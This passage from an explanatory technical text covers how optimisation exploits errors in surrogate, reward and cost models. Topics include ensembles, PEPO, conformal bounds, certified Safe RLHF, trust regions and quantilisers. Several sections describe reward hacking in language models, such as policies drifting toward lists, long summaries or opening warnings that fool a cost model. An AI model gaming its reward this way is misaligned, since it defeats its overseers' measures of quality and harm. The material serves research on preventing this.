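Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and its smallest value is zero, at Q = Q*. The pessimistic score is therefore −κ·log E_p[exp(−r/κ)]. If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², this equals μ − s²/(2κ), which is the penalised mean with c = 1/(2κ). As κ grows, the penalty keeps Q close to p, and the score approaches the mean. As κ shrinks to zero, the score approaches the lowest value possible under p, which for an ensemble is the lowest prediction among its members.

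If four members of an ensemble score an option at 1 and the fifth scores it at −3, the mean is 0.2 and the minimum is −3.

| Price κ | Exact pessimistic score | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | −1.46 | −1.40 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −6.20 |

At the lowest price, the normal formula gives a score far below every member's score, so no weighted average of the five could be that low. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few members. Hahami and colleagues estimate its typical relative error at 71 per cent for an ensemble of five, but they still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles because estimates of the distribution's finer shape are even less reliable.

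The penalty comes from the decision to guard against an adversary, not from uncertainty alone. In a standard Bayesian account of reinforcement learning, which the same paper works through, uncertainty raises the score to μ + s²/(2κ). The penalty also guards only against errors that p allows for. If all the ensemble members make the same mistake, p is centred on the wrong value but still narrow, so the penalty is small.

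### A minimum rule with a proof

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that a minimum rule can work. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the trained model still implies a reward for each answer, based on how much more likely training made that answer. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one model on each. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the L models assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to one.

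To sample from this distribution, the program draws an answer from one of the models and keeps it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's value. If the models favour different answers, the program rejects most draws and takes longer. Barla and colleagues suggest that after too many attempts, a system could reply that it does not know.

The proof has three steps:

1. With enough members, the estimated advantage of every answer over a typical answer in the data is, with high probability, no larger than the true advantage. Suppose each member independently has at least a one in four chance of not overestimating. Then the chance that all L overestimate is at most (3/4)^L, which quickly becomes small enough to cover every prompt and answer.
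2. Because the estimates are pessimistic, the final policy can fall far behind a good policy only if the estimates are poor for answers that the good policy would give. The data do not have to cover answers that no good policy would choose.
3. The estimation error shrinks as the amount of data grows, but increases with L because each member sees only one part of the data. The best L is therefore the smallest that still makes the estimates pessimistic.

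The theorem treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a finite table. It requires an ensemble of 3.5·log(XA²/δ) members, where X is the number of prompts, A the number of possible answers and δ the permitted chance of failure. For 1,000 prompts with 10 answers each and δ = 1 per cent, that is 57 members. In the experiments with real language models, two or three members gave the best results, and a larger ensemble did worse on two of the models. Those experiments used a faster approximation that applies the minimum word by word.

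PEPO still worked well in practice. As training continued, DPO's win rate against the original model rose and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76.1 per cent with a Llama model and 87.2 per cent with a Mistral model. The better of two other pessimistic methods reached 70.7 and 82.8 per cent.

The theorem does not cover errors that come from generalisation. Entries in a table do not influence each other, so ensemble members trained on separate data make separate errors. The members of real ensembles start from the same pretrained network and can all extend a pattern in the same wrong direction, even if they share no training examples.

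### What the early experiments found

Coste and colleagues used Gao's design, in which a large reward model stands in for human judgement. They optimised a language model against small reward models with 44 million parameters and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When the program chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. As the search widened, true quality did not decline with the minimum or the penalised mean, but it did decline with the ordinary mean when the labels were noisy.

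In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced the decline, but eliminating it also took a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, training to maximise the mean increased disagreement between the members about 2.5 times, while training to maximise the penalised mean increased it by only about 20 per cent. This suggests that training against the mean exploited individual members' errors. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

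Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons to test whether the source of an ensemble's diversity matters. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly varied between them. For the largest summarisation models, it averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

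The differences appeared under optimisation. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The average rose by 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning, and by 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Models that share pretraining therefore share more of their overestimates.

Ensembles of five showed the same pattern. A larger reward model judged the selected summaries against ordinary ones from the original language model:

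| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning, mean | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining, mean | 90.0% |
| Five with different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% |
| Five with different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% |

The conservative rules were better than the mean only for the smallest summarisation models, and only slightly. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, by contrast, favours taking the minimum. The choice of rule seems to matter less than how much the ensemble members differ.

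Every member of the ensemble shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against the helpfulness ensemble, about half of the answers were lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a summary that makes few claims rarely contains an error. Training against individual members generally produced the same changes, so a conservative rule had no disagreement between members to penalise.

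Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. For the delivery robot, for example, five straight lines fitted to separate sets of tests below 1 metre per second would all put the safe limit near 4.2 metres per second, when the true limit is 2. They agree because they are all straight lines. A sixth member with an x² term would fit the low-speed tests just as well but disagree sharply with the others.

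*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem about ensembles of reward models drawn independently from one training procedure. As the number of models n increases, the true reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on the average score the procedure would produce, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average score is biased, adding models makes the policy converge on the biased target. The constant in front of 1/√n can also grow exponentially as the drift penalty weakens, so stronger optimisation may need many more models to remove even the errors they do not share.

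### Errors shared across model families

Combining models from different companies, to avoid a common starting point, may not remove shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

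Replacing the members with more accurate ones can therefore make the ensemble's mean less accurate if their errors are more correlated. Five members with an error of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.2 have a mean with a standard error of 0.30. If their individual error falls to 0.4 but the correlation rises to 0.6, the standard error of the mean rises to 0.33.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine recent language models from seven families as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, so no vote among them could have given the right answer on those items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Half of the confusions on the 51 items were of one kind, wrongly labelling two statements as contradictory.

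### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Could the members' own scores show how much error they share? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that they cannot. Write the estimate of member j as ĝⱼ = g + eⱼ, where eⱼ is its error. For any function h of the options,

ĝⱼ = g + eⱼ = (g + h) + (eⱼ − h).

Each member's score for an option is the true margin g plus that member's error eⱼ, so the scores would be the same if the true margin were g + h and each error were eⱼ − h. If five members all give an option a margin of 0.5, the true margin may be 0.5, or it may be −1 with every member 1.5 too high. Distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measurement or an assumption about the errors, and cannot be done by adding more members of the same kind or using a better formula to combine them.

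Disagreement measures the part of the error that members do not share. If they have the same average error, the expected variance of their scores around the ensemble mean is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Adding this to the variance of the mean gives σ². For a fixed total error, a higher correlation lowers the disagreement and raises the error that the search can exploit, so an ensemble's members can agree most closely when averaging has reduced their error the least.

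Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from a search over K options. If the mean's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, and b is the average error, the chosen option's score exceeds its true value on average by at most

b + √(2v·log K).

This is the earlier bound on the largest of K errors, with the ensemble's variance in place of a single model's. The chosen option also falls short of the best one in the search by at most 2√(2v·log K) on average. The second bound omits the constant b because b does not change the order of the scores, although it can still make an option on the safety boundary unsafe.

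In the running example b is zero, and an unsafe option needs an error of 1 to pass. For 100 options and five independent members, the bound on the average largest error is 0.68, and the actual average is about 0.56. With five members at ρ = 0.5 the bound is 1.18 and the average about 0.97, and with infinitely many at ρ = 0.5 they are 1.07 and about 0.89. All three averages are below 1, but with correlated members the largest error still exceeds 1 often enough to produce the risks of 39 and 21 per cent in the earlier table.

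### Two outside measurements

An outside measurement can reveal error shared by all the members of an ensemble, but the measurement may have error of its own. If that error is independent and has variance τ², the differences between the measurement and the ensemble's mean have variance v + τ². The extra τ² looks exactly like shared error, because researchers have compared every member with the same inaccurate measurement.

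Afrin and Shihab's remedy uses two measurements whose errors, η₁ and η₂, are independent of each other and of the ensemble's error e. With any constant offsets removed, the ensemble differs from the measurements by e − η₁ and e − η₂. Multiplying these two differences and averaging the product over many options gives the average of e², which is v, because every term that contains η₁ or η₂ averages to zero. In a simulation with a true v of 0.625, a single measurement with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two measurements gave 0.623.

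This gives the typical size of the ensemble's error over a population of options but does not identify which options the members overestimate. The two measurements also have to be independent. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible standards. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended to prefer opposite answers on the open-ended prompts.

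The team also audited real ensembles and found that four reward models from three families had an effective number of about 1.5. The comparison used a single held-out reward model, so noise in that model may have made the four look more correlated than they were. Using four models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the answer selected from 32 from 1.19 to 0.80 with one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The selected answer's shortfall from the best available answer improved less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively.

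Another audit used mathematics problems with known answers, and five reward models each scored 32 attempts at every problem. Choosing attempts by their mean score across the five models found a correct one on 10 per cent of 120 test problems. Other ways of combining the scores, including the minimum and the penalised mean, succeeded on between 9.2 and 10.8 per cent, and none was reliably better than the mean. Using all five models improved the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The language model that produced the attempts was weak. Only 3 per cent of its attempts were correct, and 41 per cent of the problems had at least one correct attempt. A stronger language model might have revealed differences between the methods of combining scores.

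Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn the two-measurement estimate into a guaranteed limit on the error, using exact answer checking as one of the measurements. Their formula adds an allowance for sampling error to the estimated variance. With 80 pairs of attempts, the allowance was about 0.61, while the typical estimate was only 0.017. None of the resulting limits was tighter than the one already implied by the range of possible scores. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

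## Checking safety on held-out data

If every member of an ensemble makes the same error, engineers need measurements to detect it. They can keep some measured cases out of the surrogate's training, check how far its predictions miss on those cases, and make every later prediction more cautious by a matching amount. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that does this with a guarantee. Unlike SafeOpt, it doesn't require a limit on the true function's complexity or slope, which engineers struggle to supply.

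Suppose an engineer has a surrogate for the delivery robot's safety margin and makes 19 further test runs. After each run she records how much the surrogate overestimated the margin, counting underestimates as negative. She sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and the last three are 8, 11 and 15 centimetres. She subtracts the 18th error, 11 centimetres, from every new prediction, which gives a pessimistic bound of ĝ(x) − 0.11 metres.

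If a twentieth run's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all twenty, it has a 2 in 20 chance of coming 19th or 20th. It exceeds 11 centimetres only in those two places, so the bound holds with 90 per cent probability. In general, with n held-out cases and a permitted failure rate α, the engineer uses the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. She needs at least nine cases for 90 per cent coverage and at least 99 for 99 per cent.

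The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. The surrogate may be poor and its errors may have any distribution, since a worse surrogate gets a wider margin. But the 90 per cent coverage is an average over all runs and all possible sets of 19 tests. If one run in ten is fast, the bound could fail on every fast run and hold on every slow one, and its coverage would still be 90 per cent.

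### How the search breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that the twentieth run is another draw from the same source, but an optimiser picks that run because its estimated margin is high. Suppose K options have the same true margin and independent errors, and the search takes the one with the highest estimated margin. That option has the largest of the K errors, so the bound holds for it only if it would hold for all K. For a 90 per cent bound set with plenty of held-out data, the probability that it holds for all K is 0.9^K, which is 35 per cent for ten options and 0.003 per cent for a hundred.

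Extrapolation error breaks the guarantee even without such competition. An engineer fitted a straight line to the robot's slow runs, and at those speeds it overestimates the margin by at most 4 centimetres. Applying a 90 per cent bound from further slow runs lowers the predicted margin by about 3 centimetres, which reduces the highest speed the search accepts from 4.16 to 4.05 metres per second. At that speed, the robot still needs 4.1 metres to stop and has only 1 metre available.

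### Conformal intervals inside an optimiser

Ovalle and colleagues nevertheless build conformal intervals into the optimisation. One model predicts the outcome, and a second model, trained on the first one's errors, predicts their size û(x) at each design x. The method divides each held-out error by its predicted size and takes the usual quantile q of these ratios. The optimiser accepts x only if the whole interval ĝ(x) ± q·û(x) is on the safe side. The interval is wider where the second model predicts larger errors.

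Their main test concerns a reactor that turns methane into benzene and hydrogen. The optimiser sets two gas flows, the temperature, and the diameter and length of the tube to minimise cost while keeping benzene output at 50 units or more. The team sampled 1,000 designs, calculated their true output from differential equations and added noise. They then fitted four kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests. For the conformal method, the team trained on 800 of the designs and held back 200. They solved 100 versions of the problem with different costs and checked whether at least 90 per cent of the chosen designs actually produced enough benzene.

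No single model reached the target without conformal intervals. The team also tried a method by Maragno and colleagues, which trains 5 to 50 models on bootstrapped (randomly resampled) data and accepts a design if 90 per cent of the models do. These ensembles came near the target only when they were made up of neural networks, while the conformal method met it with all four kinds of model. With neural networks, the conformal method's designs cost about 7 per cent more than the ensembles' designs, but it found them around a hundred times faster because the optimiser had to handle two models instead of dozens. The method met the target because of the interval rather than better prediction, since its main network had a higher mean squared error (0.084) than the single network that missed the target (0.060).

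The other test was to find the cheapest palatable basket of 25 foods that supplies 12 nutrients. Only the conformal method reached 90 per cent, and costs differed by about 1 per cent. But nobody has a formula for palatability, so the team trained a large neural network on all 5,000 baskets in the dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained the competing methods on 2,500 of the same baskets. The test therefore measures agreement with a second network, which can share the first one's errors, rather than with the people who would eat the food.

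### Does the theorem assume away the problem?

Ovalle and colleagues prove that a design the optimiser accepts is truly safe with probability at least 1 − α. Because the search breaks exchangeability, they also have to assume that among truly safe designs, and separately among unsafe ones, passing the constraint does not change the probability that a design's interval contains the true value. They explain this assumption for the truly safe designs, where it may be roughly right if most of them pass by a wide margin.

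The proof also applies the assumption to unsafe designs that pass, taking their coverage to be at least 90 per cent. But an unsafe design passes only if its whole interval is on the safe side, so the interval misses the true value, which is on the unsafe side. Coverage among these designs is therefore zero. The assumption can hold only if no unsafe design ever passes, which is a stronger claim than the theorem itself.

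Suppose that 800 of 1,000 designs fall just short of the requirement and 200 exceed it comfortably, and that a pessimistic bound has exactly 90 per cent coverage in each group. About 80 of the unsafe designs pass, along with all 200 safe ones, so about 29 per cent of the accepted designs are unsafe even before any search. If the unsafe designs are also the cheaper ones, as they often are, the optimiser will choose one of the 80. These proportions are plausible, since no more than about a fifth of the designs in a fresh sample for the reactor met the requirement, though many of the others missed it by a wide margin.

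Ovalle and colleagues call the assumption reasonable in their setting, but acknowledge that it could fail if the accepted region favours places where coverage is poor. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because the held-out data determine which designs the optimiser may choose, and this dependence would otherwise invalidate the usual guarantee. They also checked 1,000 new reactor designs and found coverage of 95 per cent among safe designs and 89 per cent among unsafe ones. Because those designs came from ordinary sampling, the check confirms only what was already expected, that coverage holds before selection.

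The 100 optimised reactor designs are better evidence because a search chose them. They show that the intervals were wide enough in this problem even for optimised designs. But for each kind of model, all 100 came from the same surrogate and the same 200 held-out designs, while the theorem's probability is an average over many possible held-out sets. A search over 60 variables instead of five would also have far more room to find the surrogate's errors.

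### Correcting for where the search goes

A different response is to measure how the search changes the mix of options and correct for it. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, define feedback covariate shift as the situation in which data train a model, the model influences which option comes next, and the relationship between options and outcomes stays the same. If the search proposes options at random with known probabilities, they can restore the guarantee by weighting each held-out error by

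v(x) = (probability that the search proposes x) / (probability that the original sampling produced x).

Suppose nine in ten of the original designs are ordinary and the rest are unusual, while nine in ten of the designs the search proposes are unusual. Errors on ordinary designs then have a weight of 1/9 each, and errors on unusual designs have a weight of 9. If the held-out set contains 90 ordinary and 10 unusual designs, the two groups have total weights of 10 and 90. If the new design is unusual, it adds another 9, and the method treats its error as infinitely large because it is unknown. To cover 90 per cent of the total weight of 109, the margin has to be at least as large as the largest error on the ten unusual designs.

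If only five of the hundred held-out designs happen to be unusual, the known errors have a total weight of about 56 out of 65, which is less than 90 per cent. No finite margin is then enough, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. The engineer at least learns that the data cannot support a prediction for the proposed design.

This calculation works if the held-out data were not used to train the model. When data are scarce, Fannjiang and colleagues use all of them for both training and checking. For each possible outcome of the new design, they work out where the search would have gone if the new design, with that outcome, had replaced one of the measured designs in the training data. The weights then account for how each measurement influenced the search.

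A test of the method on fluorescent proteins used a dataset with measurements for all 8,192 combinations of 13 changes. A model trained on 96, 192 or 384 of these proteins proposed new ones with a probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ made the search favour high predictions more strongly. Across 2,000 trials of each setting, coverage stayed close to the 90 per cent target and never exceeded 92.4 per cent. But the intervals widened as λ rose. At λ = 6, many of the intervals from models trained on 96 or 192 proteins contained every brightness value in the dataset.

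The widening intervals were useful for red fluorescence. The chance that the lower end of the interval exceeded the brightness of a known parent protein started to fall once λ passed 2, even though predicted brightness kept rising with λ, which would have encouraged an engineer to search harder. In another test, with millions of measured variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy, almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17 per cent were at λ = 7.

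The method requires the probability that the search would propose each design. An optimiser that always returns its single best design, like the one in the reactor test, gives nearly every measured design a probability of zero, which makes the weights useless. The method suits generative models that sample their proposals, or searches that engineers can rerun many times to estimate the probabilities.

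Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) showed in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that the same approach works in principle no matter how the data depend on each other. The general calculation is impractical, but they derived feasible versions for searches that collect their own data over several rounds.

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to pick a suitable λ. But in *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee holds for a search fixed in advance, and that choosing among searches by their intervals makes the final search depend on the held-out data in a way the weights don't account for.

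Their own method makes this choice part of the calibration. It starts from a safe policy π₀ whose risk is already acceptable and an optimised policy π, and combines them into

π_β(x) ∝ min(π(x), β·π₀(x)).

Suppose the safe policy proposes a certain molecule one time in 1,000 and the optimised policy proposes it one time in ten. Setting β = 5 limits it to five times in 1,000, before rescaling. The method starts with a very small β and raises it in steps. At each step it estimates the risk using weighted data from earlier policies, with an allowance for the unknown new case, and it stops before the estimate first exceeds the limit α. Starting from the safe end matters because a search for any β that looks safe could find one whose risk the data underestimate by chance.

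For losses between 0 and 1, and α below one half, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε measures the typical relative change in the chosen β when one data point changes. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.24. The proof requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. In simulated biomolecular design, more than 80 per cent of an uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasibility rate near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60 per cent gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the policy wasted fewer trials. Such loose limits make sense where a failure only wastes an experiment. The guarantee is an average over situations and datasets, so it does not show that any particular proposal is safe.

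### Tightening the bound after each violation

A search that measures safety after every trial can correct itself as it goes. SafeOpt fixes β, the multiple of the uncertainty that it subtracts from each estimate, without regard to how many trials turn out unsafe. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, instead let β depend on how many trials have turned out unsafe. Their algorithm keeps a running total, the excess violation rate, and updates it after each trial:

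new excess = old excess + η(v − a).

Here v is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets the speed of adjustment, and a is a target slightly stricter than the permitted rate α. The next β is chosen so that the fraction of a normal distribution within β standard deviations of its mean equals the excess. For example, an excess of 0.95 gives β = 1.96.

Take 100 trials with a permitted violation rate of 10 per cent, η = 0.5 and a starting excess of zero. The formula for a gives 0.071, so each violation adds 0.46 to the excess and each safe trial subtracts 0.035. This is what happens if the run begins with several violations in a row:

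| Violations so far | Excess | Next β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.39 | Infinite |

Once β is infinite, the algorithm uses only the settings the engineer knew were safe at the start. In this example, it stays with them for 12 trials, until the excess drops below 1 and exploration can resume.

This retreat limits the number of violations. No violation can happen while the excess is 1 or more, so the excess can never exceed 1 by more than the effect of a single violation. Zhang and colleagues choose a so that the resulting cap on violations over T trials is αT. With exact safety measurements, the example can have at most ten unsafe trials in 100, regardless of the true function or how badly the surrogate fits it. A version for noisy measurements adds an allowance and keeps to the permitted rate with a chosen probability.

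No individual trial has this protection. The run in the example begins with β = 0, which means no caution at all, and learns that it needs more by trying something unsafe. Three of the ten permitted violations can come in the first three trials, and the guarantee does not limit how severe any violation is. Nor does it cover the setting that the algorithm recommends at the end, which it picks from the final predicted safe set after the last trial. Ten bad configurations in 100 may be tolerable for a wireless network, but a drone may not survive the first. (Some safety filters for robots adapt in a similar way.)

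In medicine, each test may involve a different patient. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider a study in which a new treatment must not do much worse than the standard one. The algorithm cannot count its violations directly, because nobody can observe how a patient given the new treatment would have fared on the standard one. Instead, it applies ordinary conformal prediction to data from earlier patients to get an upper bound on that unseen outcome, and counts a violation if the patient's outcome on the new treatment falls too far below the bound. Because the bound is sometimes wrong, the algorithm must aim for a slightly lower violation rate than the study permits. It stayed within the permitted rate in tests with a simulator of chemical reactions and with film ratings. A permitted rate of 1 per cent would still allow five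 patients in a trial of 500 to do unacceptably worse.

### Testing a language model before accepting it

Developers of language models usually have many spare prompts, so they can test a finished policy on prompts not used to train it. Whether this test shows that the policy is safe depends on what it measures.

Training a single reward model on general preferences mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so an answer's helpfulness can offset its harm in the score. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks people to judge the two qualities separately, then trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. Training the policy maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and raises λ while the average cost is above its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes λ as a shadow price for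 harmfulness. The procedure does not establish how likely the finished policy is to meet the limit on new prompts.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that the policy has to pass. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the policy to maximise reward under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit. The multiple is deliberately large, because training compares many versions of the policy on the same prompts and tends to favour those whose costs look too low.
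3. Let the finished policy answer the held-out prompts, and score the answers with the cost model.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the average cost: the sample mean plus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the m costs and t comes from Student's t distribution.
5. Accept the policy if the bound is no higher than the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and leave the developer to fall back on an earlier model.

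Suppose the limit is zero, the permitted chance of error is 10 per cent, and the costs of 400 held-out answers have a standard deviation of 4. The bound is then 0.26 above the sample mean. A policy with a mean cost of −0.5 passes, but one with a mean of −0.2 fails because the data do not rule out a true average above zero.

This guarantee still holds after optimisation because the search ends before the test begins. The held-out prompts are used only to accept or reject one finished policy, whereas in the reactor problem the held-out designs shaped the region that the optimiser explored. The guarantee weakens if developers test one policy after another. If they submit ten policies that are all just over the limit, and test each on fresh prompts, the probability that at least one passes is about 65 per cent.

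Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent. It never returned a policy whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Thirty successes are just enough to support the claim that the failure rate is within 10 per cent, since they rule out rates above about 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. However, every policy passed the safety test, so the safe results came entirely from the pessimistic training, and the experiment did not show the test rejecting an unsafe policy.

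They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five limits on the average cost: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, with one run for each. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's answers more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. It also judged them more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, so the extra caution did not reduce helpfulness in this test.

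### What the certificate measures

In this method, "safe" means that the average output of the cost model is below the limit. If c(x) is the learned cost of answer x and h(x) its true harm on the same scale, then

average h = average c + average (h − c).

The test bounds the first term on the right. The second is the cost model's error on the trained policy's answers, and the same cost model both guides training and scores the test. Suppose it gives a low cost to any answer that opens with a warning. Training will teach the policy to open with warnings, and its answers to the held-out prompts will get low costs for the same reason. Held-out prompts can therefore reveal that a policy has adapted too closely to the training prompts, but not that it has adapted to the cost model's mistakes.

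Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model from Safe RLHF reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a user wanted sensitive information from government databases. The answer refused and called social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) dangerous and unethical, but the cost model scored it as unsafe. They also report the opposite error, in which harmful answers pass because they avoid the words that trigger a high cost. This error is more dangerous because it lets the policy lower its cost without becoming less harmful.

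Part of the problem comes from training on comparisons. A cost model that learns which of two answers is more harmful has to give one of them a higher cost even when both are harmless. Safe RLHF also labels each answer as safe or unsafe, but five answers provide ten comparisons and only five labels. Pandit and colleagues construct a case in which the comparisons push a safe answer's cost over the limit.

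Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the labels, and comparisons determine only the differences between costs. A limit of zero or −12 therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. The certificate is still useful for comparing policies under one cost model, and it shows that a policy's low cost on the training prompts was not due to chance.

Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on safe and unsafe labels, which gives its scale a meaning, and report that it agrees with human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. They also prove that a fixed penalty can keep the average cost within a chosen distance of its limit. But this cost, too, is a learned model's output, and an agreement rate measured on a fixed set of answers may not hold for answers that training has selected for low cost.

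To get a certificate about harm, developers would have to replace the cost model in the held-out test with human judges or some other direct measurement. The statistics would hardly change. If people judged 299 randomly chosen answers from the finished policy and found none harmful, the developers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of its answers to such prompts are harmful by those people's standards. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 judged answers, none of them harmful. The result would hold only while users keep sending the same kinds of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it may fail, for instance when people learn to rephrase harmful requests so that the model no longer recognises them.

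## Limiting how far the search may go

Pessimistic bounds, ensembles and held-out checks all make the surrogate's estimates more cautious. Engineers can instead leave the surrogate unchanged and keep the search close to the options they have tested it on. This limits the damage the surrogate's errors can do, even if nobody knows where those errors are, but the search will also miss good options that are far from the data.

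### Trust regions around the data

A trust region restricts the search to options similar to those in the training data. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, use wine to illustrate why this is needed. They trained a neural network to predict critics' scores from chemical measurements, then searched for the combination with the highest predicted score. The search returned a wine with high acidity and a high pH, although acid lowers pH. Each value was within the range of the data, so separate limits on acidity and pH would not have excluded it.

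The team compared several kinds of trust region on seven mathematical functions with known minima. They fitted linear regressions, random forests and neural networks to noisy measurements of these functions, which gave 210 problems. The table compares each trust region with a search without one.

| Trust region | Options it accepts | Gap to the true minimum closed | Reduction in the surrogate's error |
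|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Hard to separate from the data by random splits | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class SVM | Inside a learned boundary around the data | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | Close to one of the better measured options | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Near the average, allowing for correlations | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | Weighted averages of measured options | 43.9% | 49.9% |
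| Principal components | Follow the data's main patterns of variation | 21.3% | 23.3% |

An isolation forest is a collection of trees that split the data at random values of random variables. Unusual options take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so the search is allowed to choose only options that end up deep in every tree. The convex hull is a looser limit because it includes any empty space between groups of measurements.

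With the isolation forest, the limited search did better than the unlimited search on 194 problems and worse on 15. When the surrogate was a neural network, the limited search's average result also beat the best measured option on five of the seven functions, so it was not just returning options already in the data.

However, the way the tests were set up favours trust regions. Shi and colleagues centred each dataset on the function's true minimum, so a search that stayed near the data also stayed near the best answer. In a second test they removed the measurements closest to the minimum, but the remaining ones still surrounded it. An engineer looking for a design better than any so far may have to search in a direction where there are no data.

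Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, learn the limit instead of choosing its shape. They train a second network, the critic, to distinguish the search's proposals from the original data, and ask for proposals that look at least as typical to the critic as the average measured design. The program penalises proposals that fall short and adjusts the size of the penalty as the search proceeds. Combined with Bayesian optimisation, this method had the best average rank in their comparison (3.8, against 5.5 for the runner-up) when each method could submit only one design.

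### Quantilisers

Inside a trust region, the search still picks the highest-scoring option, so selection error remains. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how strongly the search may favour any option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

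A q-quantiliser ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. If the reference distribution consists of plans that people ordinarily make, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks a random plan from the top-scoring 1 per cent. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes an optimiser limited to plans people might make.

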